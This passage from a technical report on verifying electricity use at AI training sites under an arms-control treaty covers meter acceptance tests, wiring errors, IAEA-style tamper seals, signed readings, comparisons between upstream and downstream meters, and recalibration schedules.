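The incidence and causes of failures at AI training sites are "not yet well understood", according to the same report. Some large sites were built quickly, like cryptocurrency mines, with relatively little redundancy, although newer ones seem to be moving towards more. The single-path estimates could therefore apply to some of the sites a treaty would cover. The old failure rates also come from loads that didn't swing as AI workloads do. A joint probably heats and cools too slowly to respond to power swings every second, but it would expand and contract each time a large run stopped and restarted, which might loosen it.

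A single pilot site would take a long time to settle the question. At the rate assumed here, joints at 160 busways would take about 22 years to produce eight failures, the number on which the Army based its estimate. The parties would get an answer much sooner by pooling fault records from many sites, including records of joints that a thermal scan found overheating before they failed.

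## Calibrating, sealing and rechecking the meter

A newly installed meter can give steady, plausible readings and still be wrong by a third. Installation-day tests should catch such mistakes. Later changes are harder to find, because the sensor is usually inside a cabinet that the operator has to open for maintenance. Seals show whether anyone has opened the cabinet, and comparing meters at different points in the power chain shows whether their readings still agree. In the 100 MW example, that comparison could reveal an undeclared 200 kW rack connected among ten declared ones.

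### Six acceptance tests

Both parties should watch these tests and sign the results. The order matters because an early mistake can make the later results meaningless.

1. Sensor direction. With the racks running, every phase should show positive power. A reversed sensor may make its phase read zero instead of negative, according to Delta Electronics, which makes power meters, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that the sensor is dead.
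2. Phase matching. The meter must pair each current with the voltage of the same phase. An electrician can hold one voltmeter probe on the meter's terminal for a phase and the other on the conductor inside the matching sensor. The voltmeter shows almost nothing if they match and 415 V if they don't.
3. Ratio setting. The inspector compares the ratio on each transformer's nameplate with the one in the meter. If the transformer is 4000:5 and the meter's setting is 3000:5, every reading is 25% low.
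4. Zero load. The crew disconnects the load but leaves the voltage on and the neighboring cables in use. Any power still showing comes from the sensor's own offset or from pickup. The Rogowski coil that could pick up 17 A from a neighboring conductor might show as much as 4 kW on one phase.
5. Known load. The crew connects a load bank, which is a set of heaters for testing power systems. Heaters have a power factor of 1, and at that value phase displacement has no effect on the power reading. The crew therefore needs to repeat the test with working servers.
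6. Reference instrument. A recently calibrated portable meter measures the same circuit for an hour, and the inspector compares the two energy totals.

If the reference instrument could itself be wrong by 0.3%, a difference of up to 0.2% between its reading and the treaty meter's shows that the treaty meter is accurate to within 0.5%. A difference of more than 0.8% shows that it is not, and anything in between is inconclusive. The reference instrument also needs its own voltage connection to the bars, because sharing the treaty meter's leads would hide any fault in them.

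### A wiring mistake that looks plausible

Phase mismatch is the most common installation problem when meters are added to existing buildings, according to eGauge's *How to verify CT phasing*. It is easy to cause because the phase order can vary within a panel. The meter maker Continental Control Systems describes one of its own panels, where the breakers near the top follow the order A, B, C and a breaker lower down follows C, A, B. An electrician who assumed the same order throughout would connect the second set of sensors wrongly.

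The table shows what a meter would display for the example 120 kW rack, running on one feed at 170 A per conductor and a power factor of 0.98, with the current lagging the voltage. All values except the power factor are in kilowatts.

| Wiring | Phase A | Phase B | Phase C | Total | Overall power factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 119.8 | 0.98 |
| Sensor A reversed | −39.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 0.33 |
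| Sensors A and B swapped | −27.0 | −12.9 | 39.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B swapped, then both reversed | 27.0 | 12.9 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 0.65 |
| All three moved one phase along and reversed | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 80.9 | 0.66 |

The fourth row could result from a well-meant repair in which an electrician sees two negative readings and reverses both sensors. This corrects the signs but leaves the total a third too low. The uneven readings across the phases would still reveal the mistake.

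The last row is more deceptive because all three phases agree. Moving the sensors one phase along adds 120° to the angle between voltage and current, and reversing them takes away 180°. The meter therefore calculates

$$P = 3VI\cos(\varphi - 60^\circ)$$

where $V$ is the voltage from each conductor to neutral, $I$ the current and $\varphi$ the true angle, here 11.5°. The result is 32% too low. Continental Control Systems warns about this combination and says that it typically causes errors of 10 to 40%.

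The power factor can reveal this wiring error. Tesla's *Power Factor (PF) Not Close to 1*, a troubleshooting guide for energy meters, treats a value below 0.8 under a real load as a possible configuration problem. A busy AI rack should be close to 0.98, so a reading of 0.66 is clearly wrong. But at light load, where the true power factor might be 0.90, a meter with the same wiring would display 0.83 and read power only 8% low. An inspector who tested only an idle rack could easily accept those readings, so the racks should be busy during the tests.

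### What can change after the tests

| Change | Effect on the reading | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Split core not fully closed | About 0.3 to 1% low for a gap of 0.02 to 0.1 mm | Latch, core faces and seal |
| Rogowski coil moved | Usually 1 to 2%, or 5% near the clasp | Spacer and clasp, against photographs from the installation |
| Another cable moved next to the coil | Up to 10% either way in the earlier example | Cable positions, then a repeat of the zero-load test |
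| One of several parallel cables left outside the sensor | Low by that cable's share of the current | Number of cables at the sensor and at the breaker |
| Ratio setting altered | Every reading changes by the same percentage | Settings and change log, against the signed record |
| Unmetered supply added | None | Cable routes, and whether a rack stays on when its declared feeds are off |

The last three problems can affect any arrangement, including one with solid-core transformers. An altered setting leaves no physical trace, and some meters have several settings that can change the reading. On one of Continental Control Systems' meters, a single setting can reverse any of the three sensors in software, and reversing one would cut the total to a third.

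A second sensor of a different type on the same conductor would help reveal slow changes. During the first outage, the crew could fit a Rogowski coil beside each split-core transformer and run both leads to a separate compartment, where inspectors could compare the readings at any time without opening the main cabinet. The ratio between the two readings would change if the transformer's core began to open, which lowers its reading, or if the coil shifted. Both sensors must be stable for this to work, but neither has to be especially accurate.

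### Seals and sealed enclosures

The closest existing practice comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A seal leaves evidence that someone opened a container but doesn't prevent them from opening it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) explains that inspectors have to examine the container, the wire or fiber that closes it, and the seal, because an intruder might cut through the container wall and leave the seal untouched.

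For decades the IAEA's main seal was a metal cap on a wire. Inspectors photographed the random scratches and solder marks inside each cap, and after removing the seal they sent it back to headquarters to compare it with the photographs. A newer passive seal that inspectors can check on site is gradually replacing it, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

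Electronic seals suit a data center better, because the operator sometimes has to open the cabinets. The model in the 2011 handbook sends a pulse of light around a fiber-optic loop about eight times a second and records the time of every opening. If anyone opens the seal's housing, it erases its cryptographic keys. The operator's staff may attach this seal themselves, as long as an inspector verifies it before anyone detaches it. A similar rule would let a data center operator open a cabinet to deal with an electrical emergency at night and then reseal it, with the event on record. The agency has started to replace this model too, and the successor was in use at eight facilities by mid-2025.

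The number of seals could become a burden. If each of the 160 busway metering points in the example had three seals, the site would need 480. The IAEA, with a core group of about 275 inspectors, verified about 27,900 seals worldwide in 2021. Fewer than 60 sites like this one would need that many.

Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, say that the sensors and data cables must be inside tamper-indicating enclosures as well as the electronics. That is difficult for a clamp-on installation. The meter itself fits in a small sealed box, but several other parts don't:

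- The sensor is around a bar in the operator's cabinet, where the operator needs access to tighten joints and replace breakers.
- The lead from the sensor carries an analog signal of less than a volt, and anyone who can reach the lead can weaken the signal.
- The voltage leads end at fuses on the live bars, which electricians must be able to reach.
- The conductor continues for many meters on both sides of the sensor, and a new connection anywhere upstream would bypass the meter.

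The conductor is probably the hardest part to protect, since nobody can seal a whole busway in a box. Inspectors have to walk its route and rely on comparisons between meters. The sensor lead is easier to protect, because a small enclosure beside the bar could hold the sensor, its latch and a converter that digitizes the signal, leaving no analog lead exposed. The enclosure would have to withstand the heat and fault currents inside a switchboard, and no standard product for this seems to exist. Baker and colleagues list suitable analog sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that still need research.

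### Signed readings

A digital signature protects readings after they leave the enclosure. The meter uses a secret key to calculate a code from each reading, the time it was taken and a serial number. If anyone changes a reading or sends an old one again, the verifier's check fails. But the check still passes if someone has tampered with the signal before it reaches the converter. Tolk and Zendel therefore require authentication at a point before an adversary could modify the data.

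They assume the adversary is a state that knows everything about the equipment except its passwords and keys, can buy a copy to practice on, and can make an exact replacement for an enclosure it has damaged. Without such protections, they write, "I don't know" is the only valid answer to whether anybody has ever tampered with the IAEA's equipment.

The IAEA doesn't share its measurements with the operator until the operator has made its declaration, because the operator could otherwise adjust the declaration to exploit measurement errors. An AI agreement could likewise require the operator to declare its work for the month before seeing the verifier's energy total. The rule would help less in a data center, where the operator can measure the same circuit with its own meters.

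Maintenance messages need protection as well. An adversary who learned that a backup battery had failed could switch the monitor off by cutting the main supply, so the IAEA keeps such messages confidential until someone has fixed the fault.

### Comparing upstream and downstream meters

Energy that passes an upstream meter should either reach a downstream meter or turn into heat on the way. If some is unaccounted for, there is an unmetered load between the meters or one of the meters is wrong. The example site has 40 pairs of transformers, each pair serving ten AI racks and a share of the other IT equipment. The table gives one day's energy for a single pair, with solid-core current transformers at the two upstream metering points and split-core ones at every downstream point. The meters' error limits are the worst-case totals at full load from the earlier error budget.

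| Item | Energy in a day | Possible error | Error as average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream, at the transformer secondaries | 53.82 MWh | ±0.66% | ±14.8 kW |
| Downstream, at the AI busways | 48.00 MWh | ±1.08% | ±21.6 kW |
| Downstream, at other IT circuits | 4.20 MWh | ±1.08% | ±1.9 kW |
| Estimated UPS losses | 1.62 MWh | between 2 and 4% of the upstream energy | ±22.4 kW |

The last three energies add up to 53.82 MWh, so the discrepancy is zero. In practice, errors could produce a discrepancy of up to

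$$14.8 + 21.6 + 1.9 + 22.4 = 60.7\ \text{kW}$$

in either direction at an honest site. The smallest discrepancy that reveals a problem is therefore about 61 kW, or 1.46 MWh a day. That is 2.7% of the load. But if the errors happen to hide 61 kW, an undeclared load has to reach about 121 kW before it is certain to cause an alarm. A 200 kW rack would always do so. A single eight-chip server drawing 10 kW probably would not.

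Small groups work much better than the whole site. If all the errors had the same sign, the limit for the site's 40 pairs together would be 2.4 MW, enough to power 12 racks.

The verifier can lower this limit by recording a baseline. Inspectors trace the circuits, confirm that nothing undeclared is connected, and measure the discrepancy at several load levels. Fixed errors then cancel out of later comparisons, leaving only meter drift and changes in the UPS losses. If all the meters drift by up to 0.1% and the losses change by up to 0.25% of the energy passing through the UPS, the limit falls from 61 kW to about 10 kW. These percentages are illustrative, and a UPS that switches to eco-mode would change its losses by more than this. An undeclared load that was already running during the baseline would also go unnoticed in later comparisons, much as training during a workload monitor's reference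 recordings can corrupt them.

The meters' clocks don't need to be very precise for daily totals. A ten-second difference between two meters moves only about 6 kWh from one day's total to the next. Recharging the UPS batteries after five minutes of use would add about 180 kWh, which would look like an extra load of 7.5 kW for a day.

This comparison can't reveal undeclared work on a declared rack, because that energy passes through both meters. It also misses a supply that branches off above the upstream meter. The IAEA makes a similar comparison, called material balance evaluation, at plants that process nuclear material in bulk. Its 2011 handbook says that detecting small amounts diverted over a long time requires the most accurate methods available, typically with errors below 1%.

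### Using meters that are already there

Traber and colleagues note that data centers are more likely than other buildings to have meters on individual systems. Using these existing meters could avoid the outages and new joints described in earlier sections. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA is legally required to make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

Tolk and Zendel say that a senior IAEA official must approve each arrangement, after a study of how someone could defeat the equipment in that use. The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the operator can't access it unless the IAEA is present. The IAEA approves and installs every software update. An operator could find the rule on updates hard to accept for a meter that also helps run its building, and a failed meter would have to wait for an inspector.

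In one plutonium processing area, for example, the operator owns a network of 142 neutron detectors that inspectors also use, with added authentication. Equipment without authentication features is harder to share, because adding them after the design is complete has proved expensive and may be impossible.

Copying the data may be easier than taking over the meter. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device from Sandia National Laboratories that connects to the operator's signal cable as close to the sensor as possible. It sends inspectors an exact, signed copy of the data without interfering with the operator's use. Sandia has tested it at the Springfields nuclear site in Britain. For a data center, such a copy would prove only what the operator's meter reported, so the verifier would still have to run the six acceptance tests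 and then seal the sensors and settings.

The utility's billing meter at the grid connection could also serve as a check on power use. A private utility has a financial reason to catch readings that are too low, which makes it useful as an independent source. It is not independent if the state running the data center also controls it. Billing data at 15-minute intervals is also too coarse to show the rhythm of power use during training.

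Even without this work, the verifier could use the operator's readings as a consistency check, as the IAEA does with data it can't authenticate. An operator that wanted to hide a load would then have to falsify its own records to match. In the example above, existing meters at the transformer secondaries could serve as the upstream meters from the first day, while the verifier waits for a planned shutdown to install its own.

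### Power monitors at nuclear reactors

Nuclear inspectors already use a reactor's energy output as evidence of forbidden production. The IAEA's thermohydraulic power monitor measures the temperature and flow of water in a research reactor's main cooling loop. It uses these measurements to calculate the reactor's power and the total energy produced, which inspectors compare with the operator's declaration. The total also helps them judge whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of material for weapons. The agency chose to measure heat rather than radiation partly because operators can rearrange a research reactor's core, which changes the radiation around it.

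A treaty power meter relies on similar reasoning, since it also checks a declared activity against a physical total that is hard to hide. But energy use is only loosely related to computation, as the A100 measurements showed.

The IAEA's experience with remote equipment applies more directly. Its unattended systems consist of sensors and a sealed cabinet with a computer and backup power. Each must run at headquarters for at least 90 days without failure before it is installed. The agency has read some systems remotely since 1997, and by 2010 it had connected 233 of them. Status messages come in every night, so technicians often learn of a fault before it stops the system. In the year to June 2025, the agency reported availability above 99.9% for its cameras, seals and other field systems, which it attributed to redundancy, modular design and preventive maintenance.

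### Recalibration intervals and outages

The intervals below are this report's own suggestions, based on how each part is likely to change. The parties could start with them and lengthen an interval if several checks in a row find no change.

| Part | Suggested check | Outage needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Meter electronics | Every year with a portable test source, and every five years in a laboratory | No, if there is a test switch |
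| Solid-core transformer | Every ten years | Yes, on one feed, for a direct test |
| Split-core transformer | Latch and reference comparison every two years | Usually, because the cabinet has to be open |
| Rogowski coil and integrator | Integrator every year, coil position every two years | Not for the integrator; usually for the coil |
| Busway-integrated sensor | Every five years, by swapping in a newly calibrated box | Yes, normally for the whole busway run under US rules |
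| Hall-effect sensor on direct current | Zero reading every six months | The current has to be off, on one feed at a time |
| Voltage leads and fuses | At every planned shutdown | Yes |

A test source applies a known voltage and current to the meter through the test switch. This checks the meter's electronics but not the current sensors. To test the sensors, a crew places a reference sensor on the main conductor. In a switchboard, the crew would normally switch off the feed once to fit the reference sensor and again to remove it. The permanent second sensor described earlier avoids both interruptions.

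Testing the electronics at 160 metering points every year would take one team about four weeks, at an hour per point. The verifier could instead test a random quarter of them, choosing the meters on arrival so that the operator couldn't prepare. A broken seal, an unexplained gap in the data or a shift in the upstream comparison should trigger an immediate recheck of the meters concerned.
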